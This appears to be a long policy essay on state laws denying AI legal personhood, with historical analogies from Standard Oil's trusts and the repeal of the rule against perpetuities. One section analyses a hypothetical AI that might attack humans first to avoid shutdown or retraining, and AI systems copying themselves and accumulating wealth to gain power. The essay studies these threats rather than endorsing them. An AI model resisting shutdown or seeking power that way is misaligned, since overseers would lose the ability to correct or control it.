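In *Denying Personhood to AI* (May 2026), Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander studied bills to deny AI legal personhood introduced in twelve states since 2022. They found that the main motives were religion, holding humans liable for harm, child safety and, especially before 2025, opposition to legal rights for nature. In *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary for LessWrong, they describe the results as the first comprehensive record of the movement.

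The environmental motive is clearest in Idaho. Deseret News reported that the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said people across the country were seeking personhood for nonhuman entities to limit access to natural resources. The Idaho Freedom Foundation presented the bill as a defence of property rights, including the right to "own and control animals, natural resources and technology". On this view the ban protects people who own AI systems, because a system with its own rights might be harder to own. These owners would be an interest group in favour of the ban.

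Arguments for these laws often combine religion and liability. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has appealed to the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. He also wants to stop people from using "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to AI Humanist's *What is a person?*. In Tennessee, one sponsor wanted to separate machines from "God-created life" and the other mentioned suicides among teenagers who had formed attachments to chatbots. Smith, Caviola and Alexander find the child-safety argument especially weak because a child can become just as attached to a chatbot that has no legal rights.

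Many of the bills share nearly identical wording, and the study found ample evidence of coordination between states. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list and definitions. The Missouri House's *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* also shares much of its language with Ohio's bill. Copying is normal in American lawmaking, but it makes the number of bills a poor guide to how many legislators thought carefully about AI.

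The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023) show that the North Dakota Family Alliance, a Christian advocacy group, testified for the bill in both chambers. Two residents sent letters with the same sentences about human dignity, probably copied from a circulated template. Olson's theory helps explain this turnout. A group that already has members, staff and a mailing list can take up a new issue easily, while token holders would have to build all of that first.

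North Dakota's original draft also threatened ordinary businesses, because it barred corporations and governmental entities from receiving personhood "or any right personhood entails". It exempted existing companies, but read literally it could have left new ones unable to own property. The sponsor told the House committee that he would accept an amendment on this point, but the House passed the bill without one. At the Senate hearing on 6 March, the director of the North Dakota Catholic Conference opposed the bill and the state chamber of commerce testified as neutral. Two days later the committee rewrote the bill so that organisations still counted as persons. The minutes do not show that the chamber caused the change. Although the chamber sent a representative, the minutes list no witness who spoke for people with money in AI systems.

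### The missing opposition

Smith, Caviola and Alexander found "virtually no organized opposition" to the bills. They think the bills are premature, so they had good reason to report any opposition they found. The closest thing to an exception is a lawsuit by the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asked a Utah court to hold that state's law unconstitutional, a ban that covers both animals and AI. The Regulatory Review reported the case as still pending in June 2026.

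The lack of complaints from people with a stake in AI wealth counts against the claim that ownership limits create a lobby for their own repeal. Idaho's law has been in force for more than four years, and legislators in eleven other states have given opponents a chance to object. Written testimony is easy to submit. Truth Terminal had made AI wealth famous well before Tennessee voted, and by then many people held tokens connected with AI agents. If those people saw the bans as a threat, at least a few should have complained.

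Human beneficiaries of AI-controlled wealth may have had no reason to oppose Tennessee's act. In the hypothetical example of a hundred token holders, repeal was worth $3 million because it gave them secure claims on an agent's property. Repealing Tennessee's act would give them no such claims, since it would only restore the earlier law, under which an AI system also owned nothing. V in Olson's inequality is then close to zero, and even a $20,000 campaign would be a waste of money. People who understand their interests would therefore be expected to stay silent.

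The lack of lobbying so far is weak evidence that no lobby will form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of hearing nothing this early is 90% if a lobby will eventually form and 98% if it won't. Someone who began with a 50% estimate that a lobby would form should lower it only to 48%. Idaho and North Dakota passed their laws when hardly any AI agents had money, so the lack of lobbying there should count for even less.

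Ohio's bill would be a better test because it could cost companies money. If it advances and companies that use AI agents still don't object, that would weaken the claim much more. But a company could object without supporting AI ownership. A software firm, for example, could want agents to hold management jobs while it keeps everything they earn. The beneficiaries might also ignore the bans and ask a friendlier state to allow a new kind of company, which would relax the law too.

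### The safety argument for AI economic rights

The best-developed argument for letting AI systems own property is about human safety. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein made it in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024. They consider a future AI system that has its own goals, can plan over long periods, and is powerful enough to harm people. Humans might shut the system down or retrain it because they fear it, and it might attack them first because it expects this.

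They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. The payoffs below are invented, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, the humans get 4 by attacking and only 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by fighting back and 0 by doing nothing. Either way they should attack, and the AI can reason the same way. Both sides end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise of peace does not help, because neither side has a reason to keep it.

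Salib and Goldstein propose solving this by giving the AI the legal powers it needs to trade. Suppose each side gains an extra half point a year from trade for as long as peace lasts. Over ten years, peace is worth 8 to each side (the original 3 plus 5 from trade), while a surprise attack still brings 4 and ends the trade. Each side now does better by keeping the peace if it expects the other to do the same. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by fighting, which brings it 1 instead of 0, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

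An AI needs several legal powers to trade with humans. A contract lets it do a job now in return for payment later. Property rights stop the customer, or the company that built the AI, from taking the payment back. The right to sue gives it a remedy if someone cheats. Without these powers, an AI that is promised payment has to rely on the goodwill of whoever made the promise. A rule against switching AI systems off would not have the same effect on its own, because it would burden humans without giving them a reason to follow it, whereas trade gives both sides something to lose.

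Ownership could also make an AI system answerable for harm, because a court cannot usefully fine something that has no money. Alexander and Caviola suggest that an agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a judge could deter it by threatening to take those resources away. The agent would not have to be conscious for this to work. Corporations are not conscious and still respond to fines, though the threat affects humans who care about their money and jobs. Whether an AI system would respond the same way is an unsettled empirical question.

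The argument also assumes that humans will continue to have something to sell. If AI systems could eventually do all human work at almost no cost, the gains from trade might become too small to matter, and the original dilemma would return. The argument is also less useful for present systems. Alexander and Caviola think that today's large language models probably should not receive legal personhood, and that existing liability law can deal with the harm these models cause.

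### The danger of AI wealth

The main reply is that property gives its owner power. Alexander and Caviola themselves list the risk that an AI system could use property, contracts and companies to gain wealth or political influence at everyone else's expense. Unlike a human, an AI system can also copy itself. If each copy could own property, one successful system might become thousands of investors with the same aims.

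Trade can shift power even when both sides gain from every deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI systems own 0.1% of all wealth and reinvest nearly everything, so their holdings grow by 20% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. Humans get richer every year, but after about 45 years the AI systems own half of all wealth. By then the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's game may have changed. An AI system that can supply most of its own needs loses less by ending trade, and it has more resources for a fight. Humans may foresee this and attack while they still can.

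Several well-known critics worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous AI system. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, attribute this worry to the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman. Alexander and Simon reply that it depends on the kind of legal person an AI system becomes. Humans are natural persons, with fundamental rights that no state may revoke, whereas a corporation is a person only because the state created it, and the state can dissolve it. If AI systems got economic rights through companies, the government could revoke those rights by dissolving the companies, which it already knows how to do.

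But that answer creates a problem for Salib and Goldstein's argument, which works only if the AI system expects to keep its property. The easier it is for a government to dissolve the company and take its assets, the less the system has to gain from peaceful trade. Allowing seizure only after a court finds serious danger might be a reasonable compromise, but the AI system would still have to trust human courts, and humans would have to trust their own judgement about what is dangerous.

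The existing personhood laws offer little protection against this danger. An AI system could accumulate wealth through a company in Tennessee about as easily as in a state with no such law. Alexander and Caviola would prefer narrower bans, for example on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. Such bans would do more to limit AI-controlled wealth, but they would also cost nominees, sponsors and token holders money, which would make them more likely than the present laws to produce the missing lobby for AI economic rights.

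### Campaigners with no money at stake

People who campaign for AI systems mostly want something other than property rights. In August 2025, the Guardian reported on the United Foundation of AI Rights, a tiny group that Texas businessman Michael Samadi founded with a chatbot called Maya. Three humans and seven AI systems ran it, by Samadi's count. Its main concern was protecting AI systems from deletion and forced obedience, but it has not won a legal right for any of them.

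Users of the chatbot model GPT-4o had more success. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested online, some because they thought of it as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite another round of protests. The users gained about six months of access to a product. They also showed that people can organise quickly around a particular AI system without a financial stake in it, which token holders have not yet done. In Yandle's terms, they would make good Baptists for token holders who want AI ownership.

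Companies have made some concessions voluntarily. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models and the models' possible welfare. The promise does not allow the models to hold money.

Public support for AI personhood is also limited. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021), a survey of 1,061 American adults, found that about a third would grant personhood to a sentient AI system. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reported that in 2023, 38% of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI and 69% supported a ban on developing it. Both surveys asked about AI that can feel, so support for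 letting an ordinary trading agent own property is probably lower.

Public support for AI rights may depend on how people imagine those rights. In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked online users about 11 possible rights for future machines. The users opposed most of them but favoured protection from cruel treatment. They became more positive after reading that some other non-humans already have legal rights. A lobby for AI ownership might therefore do better by comparing AI systems with corporations than by asking for a right that sounds new. For now, legislators who vote for a personhood ban have little reason to fear losing votes over it.

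## The Standard Oil trust and New Jersey's holding company law

The state bans on AI personhood have cost hardly anyone money so far, which may be why nobody with a financial stake has fought them. In the 1880s, a limit that generally barred American corporations from owning shares in each other cost people a great deal of money. The men who controlled the Standard Oil companies got around it by giving their shares to nine trustees. In 1888 New Jersey began to let corporations hold each other's shares directly. The case involves a legal limit, human nominees, large profits and a repeal, but historians disagree about why New Jersey acted.

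### Why one corporation could not own another

American judges held that a corporation could do only what the law expressly allowed, plus whatever its main business required. Lamoreaux (2023) explains in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age* that buying another company's shares did not count as a requirement, so a corporation needed specific permission, which state laws rarely gave. The Illinois Supreme Court dissolved the Chicago Gas Trust in 1889 because holding other companies' stock was not a lawful business purpose. Merging was also hard because all the shareholders had to agree. A rich person could still buy control of several companies, but that tied up much of his own fortune.

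These rules were part of a wider effort to stop companies from becoming too powerful. Legislators had once given charters with special privileges to their political friends, and voters resented it. The general incorporation laws that replaced those charters let anyone form a company on the same terms, but many also capped a company's size. In 1875, for example, New York limited manufacturing companies to $2 million of capital.

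### The nine trustees

Standard Oil, an Ohio corporation, had about 4% of the country's oil-refining capacity in 1870. By the early 1880s it controlled about 90% of the refiners, although Ohio law barred it from owning their shares. Its leaders first tried a trust with three trustees in 1879, when the business consisted of some thirty corporations, according to a government argument that Applied Antitrust reproduces. EBSCO's *Standard Oil Trust is Organized* reports that this worked badly because nobody had provided for replacing a trustee who died and the trustees had no real power over the managers.

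Samuel Dodd, Standard's chief lawyer, apparently wrote the agreement of 1882 that solved most of these problems. The Ohio Supreme Court's *State v. Standard Oil Co* describes how it worked:

1. Shareholders in the various companies transferred their shares to nine trustees, who became the legal owners and could vote them.
2. Each shareholder received trust certificates with the same face value as the shares.
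3. The trustees used their votes to choose the companies' directors, and could choose themselves.
4. The companies paid their dividends to the trustees, who pooled the money and paid dividends on the certificates.

A refiner who had owned shares in one company now earned part of the whole group's profits, so he gained little by undercutting the others. The trustees held 34,993 of the Ohio company's 35,000 shares, with a face value of almost $3.5 million. The company's seven directors each held one of the remaining shares.

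The trustees were nominees, but they also owned much of what they held. An 1892 document on PageTutor assigns John D. Rockefeller, one of the trustees, 256,854 of the 972,500 parts into which the trust's holdings were divided, or about 26%. His money came from the profits of the combined business. If a corporation had held the shares instead, he would have kept those profits and had less to fear from the courts. He therefore had no financial reason to defend the limit, unlike the nominee in the earlier invented example, who lived on a fee that repeal would have ended.

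He could also have paid for a campaign against it by himself. With F at 0.26, Olson's inequality holds for any change whose value to the group is more than about four times its cost. If Standard's owners did not lobby for a new law, the free-rider problem was probably not the reason.

### Ohio takes the trust to court

The New York Senate and the US Congress both investigated the trust in 1888, and the agreement became public. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, then sued the Ohio company. According to Ida Tarbell's history of the company, in The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, Marcus Hanna, a powerful Ohio businessman and Republican, was among those who tried to talk Watson out of the suit. If they had succeeded, Ohio would in effect have relaxed its limit by not enforcing it.

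The company argued that its shareholders had signed the agreement as private individuals, so the corporation had done nothing. The court rejected this in March 1892. All the shareholders, officers and directors had signed, and the agreement gave control of the company to an organisation based in New York. The judges treated the agreement as an act of the corporation that it had no power to perform.

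The court also argued that such limits served the public interest. It accepted that the trust might have made oil better and cheaper, but said that monopolies do not usually do this, and that a company can raise its prices again after lowering them to crush competitors. The judges thought a republic was better off with many independent businesses than with a few employers and a mass of employees. Two years earlier, the New York Court of Appeals had objected that one company in the sugar trust had stopped refining on the orders of the trust's board, reducing the supply of sugar.

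Watson wanted the court to revoke the company's charter, but Ohio law gave the state only five years to bring such a case. The court instead ordered the company out of the agreement. It also forbade the company to pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote its shares.

The trustees wound up the trust slowly. Anyone who surrendered certificates received a small piece of every company. On the figures above, a hundred certificates would have brought about 3.6 shares in the Ohio company and small amounts of stock in the others. The lawyer Joseph Choate said in 1894 that he owned a hundred and had never bothered to convert them. According to The Observatory's *Conclusion*, the trustees seemed content to leave things as they were. Another court document from Applied Antitrust shows that federal prosecutors later alleged that the trust had dissolved in a way that preserved control. That is easy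 to believe, since a few large holders would have received big blocks of shares in every company. Lamoreaux also concludes that Standard evaded the Ohio order.

### New Jersey's new law

New Jersey had already begun to offer an alternative. On 17 April 1888, four years before the Ohio decision, the state approved one act that made mergers easier and another that let corporations hold stock in other corporations in certain cases. It passed more statutes in 1889. Jerneck (2015), in *Taxing Conditions*, calls the state's revised act of 1896 the first modern corporate law. It let a corporation exist forever, take up any lawful business and own stock in other corporations, while its investors had limited liability.

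A *holding company* is a company whose main business is owning other companies. It can do everything the nine trustees did. Investors exchange their shares in the separate firms for shares in the holding company, and its directors vote the stock and collect the dividends. But the company is a legal person that does not die and need replacing as a trustee does, and a state that has authorised holding companies cannot easily call one a fraud on its corporation law.

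The trusts took advantage of New Jersey's holding company law. Yablon's *The historical race competition for corporate charters* lists the cotton-oil, sugar, rubber and cordage combinations among those that incorporated in the state well before 1896. Standard Oil also had a New Jersey company by then, but did not complete its move until 1899, when that company acquired the stock of the group's other companies. The acquisition was at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911), which led to the group's break-up under federal antitrust law.

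### Trusts, lawyers and the state treasury

Yablon thinks New Jersey initially designed its law to help the trusts escape restrictions by other governments. The trusts' lawyers may well have asked for it. But New Jersey was a popular place to incorporate before the trusts were in trouble. In 1881 and 1882, more firms incorporated there than in Pennsylvania, a much larger industrial state. According to Lamoreaux, legislators noticed companies arriving from elsewhere, wanted more tax revenue, and deliberately made the state more attractive to them.

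Grandy (1989), in *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929*, also describes the change as a trade. Companies got a liberal law, and the state got incorporation fees and franchise taxes (charges for the right to exist as a corporation there). Jerneck reads Grandy as arguing that the state needed the money because it had failed to tax its railroads properly in the 1880s.

Jerneck agrees that revenue was important but doubts that New Jersey was in financial trouble. The state ran a deficit only three times between 1840 and 1915, and the largest, in 1866, probably came from the Civil War. Politicians wanted the money because it let them provide services without taxing voters directly. New Jersey's governors said so in speeches to the legislature, and warned that other states were competing for the same companies. These speeches make this the best-documented motive, though politicians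 who had done the trusts a favour would also have preferred to give the budget as their reason.

According to Jerneck's study of the votes, many New Jersey politicians opposed letting corporations limit competition, and the assembly that passed the acts of 1888 voted in seemingly contradictory ways on bills to loosen and tighten corporate law. Members who were lawyers voted more consistently. Some of the others may not have understood what the right to own stock would allow, so the legislature as a whole may not have had a plan.

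James B. Dill, a corporate lawyer and later a judge on New Jersey's highest court, matters more to what came afterwards. Dill's *The Statute and Case Law of the State of New Jersey* (1910) annotated the 1896 act and supplied forms for companies. He was also close to the firms that sold incorporation services. Online Books Page's *More about James B. Dill* lists under his name an 1899 state commission report on banking and trust-company law, published by the Corporation Trust Company of New Jersey. Yablon dates that company's founding to the 1890s. So even if Dill and his associates shaped the 1896 revision, the business of selling New Jersey charters seems to have grown mainly after the state relaxed the limit, and its owners then had a reason to keep the law as it was.

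Similar businesses soon appeared elsewhere. Yablon describes 1902 advertisements in a lawyers' magazine for incorporation in Delaware, Maine and South Dakota. One for South Dakota read "This beats New Jersey."

### What the state earned

By 1896 New Jersey was "practically out of debt", according to its governor, and levied no statewide taxes. By 1905 it was returning some of the school tax to local governments. Charter fees and franchise taxes partly paid for this, but New Jersey also taxed railroads, so the lack of statewide taxes does not show what share of the budget came from companies from other states.

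That share matters because the same income is worth more to a small government. Lamoreaux takes this point from the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who argued that only small states could earn enough, relative to their budgets, to make selling charters worthwhile. Jerneck finds that, across 46 states between 1889 and 1915, those that relied more on corporate taxes were more likely to let corporations own stock and less likely to pass an antitrust law.

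New York did not act first, although it was the country's business centre. Jerneck attributes this to the companies that gave most to the state's political parties, which were in transport, communications, gas, electricity and insurance and had little interest in a law that mainly helped manufacturers. New Jersey needed only to find companies willing to incorporate there, and they could come from any state.

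### The reversal of 1913

In 1913, Woodrow Wilson's last year as governor, New Jersey passed seven laws, known as the "Seven Sisters", that tightened its rules on corporations and trusts. By the usual account, companies then left for Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's earlier law in 1899 and kept it unchanged. New Jersey soon backed down for fear of losing its revenue from corporate charters, but Delaware has kept its lead.

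Yablon shows that the decline began earlier. New York had overtaken New Jersey in total incorporations by 1901. Over the following decade, annual incorporations quadrupled in New York and almost tripled in Delaware, while New Jersey's fell slightly. In a paper reviewed on Jotwell, Sarath Sanga also attributes the decline to the states that copied New Jersey's law, not to Wilson. Statutes are easy to copy, so a state that relies on income from one has little protection against a rival that charges less.

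Reformers had tried several times since 1896 to restrict the New Jersey law and failed. Jerneck argues that they succeeded in 1913 because the state had reassessed its railroads in 1906 and 1908 and so relied less on other corporate taxes. Falling charter business would also have made politicians more willing to restrict the law, because the state would lose less revenue by doing so.

New Jersey's later retreat did not bring the business back. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* attributes lasting dominance in this market partly to "legal infrastructure, not just statutory text". A company choosing where to incorporate may care about a state's courts and lawyers as well as its statutes, and a rival state needs longer to develop those courts and lawyers than to copy a statute.

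### Did the trustees cause the repeal?

Ohio's limit gave the owners of Standard Oil a reason to use trustees, and the arrangement made them rich. There is much less evidence that the trustees lobbied New Jersey. Standard kept its trust for four years after New Jersey's first act and took eleven to move completely, which suggests that its trustees did not urgently want a new law. Other trusts moved faster and may have lobbied more.

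The trusts may not have needed to organise, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right to own stock is worth $50,000 to each of 40 trusts, and that a campaign for it costs $200,000. No trust gains by paying for the campaign alone, so each may wait for the others. A state can avoid this problem, which is Olson's, by passing the law without being lobbied and selling the right to each trust separately. If it charges $5,000 for a charter, all 40 will buy one, because only those that pay get the right, and the state will collect $200,000.

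This seems to describe New Jersey better than the original five steps do. The limit helped cause its own repeal, since the trusts would not have paid for a right they already had. But they acted mainly as customers, and the state's interest in revenue was the main political reason for the repeal. A small state that needs money could therefore remove limits on AI economic rights, much as states later competed for trust money, even if no lobby for those rights appears in the lobbying registers.

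Other governments also became stricter once people saw how easily Standard had avoided Ohio's law. Several states and then Congress passed antitrust laws. By Jerneck's count, 24 states did so between 1889 and 1915, while 22 allowed corporations to own stock. States could also refuse to let a New Jersey company do business there, or make it obey their own corporation laws. Lamoreaux therefore rejects the idea that New Jersey started a general "race to the bottom". By 1903 a contemporary report counted only six other states that let corporations hold each other's stock, though it seems to have missed Ohio. Several states in the West and Southwest were still prosecuting the trusts vigorously.

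### Would holding companies have become legal anyway?

The business historian Alfred Chandler thought that large corporations won because they were more efficient, and that the law adapted to them. In his account, quoted by Jerneck, industry needed a law that allowed holding companies, and New Jersey's legislature "quickly obliged". Standard Oil partly supports this view. According to The Observatory's *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, the company's committees received daily reports on crude oil, manufacturing methods, freight rates and markets, and passed what they learned to the nine trustees. Separate companies would have struggled to match that. But the committees also tracked what each surviving independent refiner was doing, and this information would have been just as useful for driving those refiners out of business.

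Other evidence is less favourable to Chandler. Jerneck cites the sociologist William Roy, who found that industries with high productivity, rapid growth or heavy capital needs were no more likely than others to adopt the corporate form. Gerald Berk found that small railroads could be as efficient as large ones. If efficiency had been the main force, these differences should have mattered more.

The later history still suggests that legalisation was coming. New York let corporations own stock in 1890, Pennsylvania in 1901, Ohio in 1902 and Massachusetts in 1903, while Illinois waited until 1919 and California until 1931. Most of these states had little hope of funding themselves from charter fees. Lamoreaux, following the legal historian Harwell Wells, thinks they were mostly updating old laws as businesses grew. Canada's federal company law also made large combinations easy, without the provinces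 having to compete for charters. Yablon notes that most corporate-law scholars now regard New Jersey's changes as reasonable and efficient.

But some states that relaxed the limit for other reasons did not go as far as New Jersey. New York's law banned combinations that created a monopoly. Ohio let a corporation buy stock only in companies that were "kindred but not competing", so an oil refiner could perhaps have bought a barrel maker but not another refiner. New Jersey's act of 1896 had no antimonopoly clause, and the companies most willing to pay for a charter there were those that wanted to buy their competitors.

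## Perpetual trusts and the repeal of the rule against perpetuities

New Jersey collected fees and taxes from the corporations that used its new law. When American states competed for family trusts a century later, none charged a fee for creating one, and the states that gained the most business did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts. States still repealed or loosened the *rule against perpetuities*, a roughly 300-year-old limit on how long such trusts could last, largely because bankers and trust lawyers asked them to.

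The rule against perpetuities restricts how long a dead person's instructions can govern property that someone else holds. It is not strictly an ownership limit, because it does not bar anyone from owning property. But its repeal is still an example of nominees, in this case trustees, lobbying to loosen a limit.

### How the rule worked

Suppose Ruth puts $1 million into a trust in 1990. A bank is the trustee, so it owns and invests the money. It must pay the income to her daughter Anna for life, then to Anna's children for their lives, and so on down the generations. The youngest member of the family is Ruth's granddaughter Clara, who is two.

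A claim on a trust is *contingent* while it is uncertain who will get the property or whether some condition will be met. Under the rule, a contingent claim must become certain, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when the trust began. If Clara outlives the rest of the family and dies at 85, in 2073, Ruth's trust can run until 2094. The bank must then hand the money to the descendants entitled to it, who can spend it as they like. (Strictly, the rule limits when claims become certain and not when trusts end, but lawyers usually treat these as the same.)

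The original rule was harsh. Dukeminier and Krier (2003), in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, explain that a claim was void from the start if there was any chance, however small, that it would become certain too late. If Ruth had left the capital to Anna's grandchildren after the deaths of Anna's children, the gift would have failed even if Anna was 70, because the law presumed that she could still have another child. Lawyers learned to add a saving clause that ends the trust just in time. Reformers also softened the rule, though they kept a time limit. In 1947 Pennsylvania told its courts to wait and see what happened, and a uniform act of 1986, which about half the states adopted, offered a flat 90 years as an alternative.

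### Why judges distrusted the dead hand

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities between about 1680 and 1833, after centuries of trying to stop landowners from tying up their estates. A statute of 1285 had let an owner bind land to his descendants forever. The judges came to dislike this and let the current holder break the arrangement with a staged lawsuit. Lawyers for the landed families then found other ways to tie up land, and the judges created the rule to limit them.

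The time limit was a compromise. A father might have good reason to keep land away from an incompetent son, but he could judge only the relatives he knew, not people who had not been born, so his control had to end at about the time the next generation grew up. The judges also wanted land to stay on the market, because land that nobody can sell may never reach the person who would use it best. Adam Smith also objected to tying up land forever on grounds of fairness, because he thought it rested on the absurd idea that later generations do not have "an equal right to the earth".

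### What changed in 1986

Since 1916, the federal estate tax has applied to what people leave at death. No estate tax is due on Ruth's trust when Anna dies, because Anna's right to the income ends at her death. Rich families used this loophole for seventy years. In 1986 Congress closed most of it with the *generation-skipping transfer tax*, which taxes a trust at the top estate tax rate when its benefits pass to the next generation.

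But Congress let each person exempt $1 million. The exemption covers the original money and all its growth for as long as the trust lasts, and Congress left that length of time to state law. Ruth's exemption would run out by 2094 in a state with the old rule, but would never run out in South Dakota, which had already abolished the rule.

Richard Nenno, who wrote a book on Delaware trusts, calculated that $1 million growing at 5% a year would become $131.5 million after a century if it stayed exempt from the tax, but only $10.4 million if taxed every 25 years. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) cite his figures in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* but are sceptical of the assumptions behind them. A family that spent the income would end up with far less.

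Before 1986, hardly anyone wanted a perpetual trust. Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota allowed them by 1983, but in 1985 the average trust account in those states held between $224,000 and $257,000, compared with a national average of $393,000. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, found that repeal did not increase a state's trust business until Congress enacted the generation-skipping transfer tax in 1986. Some people may not have known that they could control their money forever, but most of the later demand seems to have come from people who wanted to avoid tax.

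### How many states have given way

In 1995 Delaware became the first state to abolish the rule for trusts after the tax change. Eight more states followed between 1997 and 2000, and another nine by late 2005, for a total of 21 counting the three early ones. Some kept a limit in name, with Utah and Wyoming choosing 1,000 years and Florida 360. The law professor Adam Hirsch told Dukeminier that Florida's banking lobby had wanted full repeal, but legislators preferred to keep some limit. He was "quite certain" that they had picked the number arbitrarily.

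Counts of the states that have repealed the rule differ because it is unclear when a long limit amounts to repeal. Sitkoff writes in *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection* that nearly half the states have abolished the rule for trusts, in law or in effect, since 1986. McCouch writes in *Who Killed the Rule Against Perpetuities?* that more than half have abolished or substantially weakened it, which could include Washington, with its limit of 150 years. Minnesota has since joined them, ending its restriction under the 90-year uniform act on 1 August 2025, according to *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*, a page by the law firm Gislason. "More than half" is therefore the safest current figure.

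Some of these trusts may be invalid. Nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", yet five of those states have statutes meant to allow perpetual trusts, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* (2014), a summary of an article by Horowitz and Sitkoff.

### The estimate of $100 billion

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach made the first statistical study of how much money repeal attracted. No public register lists private trusts, so the two researchers used the annual reports that banks and other institutional trustees file with federal regulators, which give the total trust assets and number of accounts in each state. The study covered 1985 to 2003. During that period, 17 states either dropped the rule or began to benefit from having dropped it earlier, as the three early states did.

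Trust assets in a state that repealed the rule could have grown just because the stock market rose. The study therefore compared the change in each repealing state with the change over the same years in states that kept the rule. For example, if assets grew by $10 billion in a state that repealed the rule and by $4 billion in a state that kept it, the estimated effect of repeal would be $6 billion. The study also adjusted for population, personal income and other changes in trust law.

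| What the study compared | Estimated effect on a state's trust assets |
|---|---|
| Repeal, with no other adjustments | $6.6 billion |
| Repeal, adjusted for population, income and other trust laws | $6.0 billion |
| The same, allowing each state its own long-term trend | $4.0 billion |
| Repeal in a state that taxed trusts from elsewhere | no detectable effect |
| Repeal in a state that did not tax them | $14 billion, or about $7.5 billion on a more cautious reading |

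Multiplying $6 billion by 17 states gives $102 billion, rounded to $100 billion in the headline figure. That was about a tenth of all trust assets reported for 2003. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion. Using the $4 billion estimate instead would give about $68 billion.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach also describe the average gain as 20%, although $6 billion is nearly a third of the $19 billion that the average state held in 2003. The figures differ because the 20% comes from a separate calculation of proportional changes, which gives less weight to states with very large holdings, such as New York and Delaware. The average account grew by about $200,000, while the national average account size was about $1 million.

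The reports do not distinguish old trusts that moved from new ones that families would otherwise have set up in another state. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach think most were new, because existing trusts already had terms that complied with the rule. They also checked for bank mergers, which can shift assets between states on paper, and left out the affected years for Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The total is probably too low in one respect, since it excludes trustees who did not report to federal regulators. The total is also old, and the effect seemed to build up over about ten years, while most of the repealing states had repealed the rule only in the late 1990s or later.

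The result on state income tax is the most useful for explaining why states acted. Repeal attracted trust money only to states that did not tax the income of trusts that non-residents set up for other non-residents. This makes sense, because people who go to another state to avoid one tax will not choose a state that charges them a different one. Maryland repealed the rule in 1998 but taxed such trusts, and it never attracted nearly as much trust business as neighbouring Delaware. The states that gained business therefore earned no direct revenue from it, though they may have collected some indirectly through taxes on banks, lawyers and their employees.

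### Bankers, trust companies and lawyers

If direct revenue did not drive the repeals, lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation. The law professor Joel Dobris summed up the politics as "When the bankers want something, they get it." The legislative records also support this explanation. According to the official summary of Delaware's bill, Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had gained "a competitive advantage over Delaware in attracting assets held in trusts". The stated purpose of New Jersey's bill was to let banks and trust companies offer "dynasty trusts" like those available in other states, and the trade press reported that the New Jersey Bankers Association had sponsored it. In Connecticut, local banks and lawyers argued that wealthy families were taking their business elsewhere.

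Trustees had good reason to want repeal, because they usually charge a percentage of the assets each year. In 2004 the Northern Trust Company in Chicago charged $28,500 a year for a $3 million trust. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach estimate that, at typical rates, the $100 billion was worth perhaps $1 billion a year in commissions, though they call this figure very rough. That averages about $60 million a year for the trustees in each of the 17 states. A few large trust companies would have received much of it, so Olson would have expected them to organise.

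A small group can be enough to change trust law. In 1997 Alaska passed a law that let people protect their own assets from creditors by putting them in trust. A New York trust lawyer, his brother and an Alaska lawyer had the idea on a fishing trip and drafted the statute. Alaska also allowed perpetual trusts that year. The brother later ran the Alaska Trust Company, and by 2002 the New York lawyer guessed that it had set up "700 or so" perpetual trusts.

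The wealthy families who created the trusts had less need to lobby. A family in Connecticut could set up a perpetual trust in South Dakota without any change in Connecticut law, by naming a South Dakota trustee and perhaps paying a second lawyer. But the family's bank and lawyer in Connecticut could then lose its business, which gave them a reason to fight the state's rule against perpetuities.

Something similar could happen with AI-controlled wealth. If the backers of an AI agent can easily use a company in a permissive state, they may never ask their own state to change its law. The local lawyers and trust companies who lose their business might ask for the change instead.

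These trustees also stood to gain from repeal, whereas the nominee in the earlier invented example stood to lose from it. The rule against perpetuities forced trustees to give up the assets eventually, so repeal let them keep charging fees. Nominees for AI systems might likewise campaign for laws that let them hold more property for longer, but oppose any law that let the AI systems hold it themselves.

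### Descendants and the public

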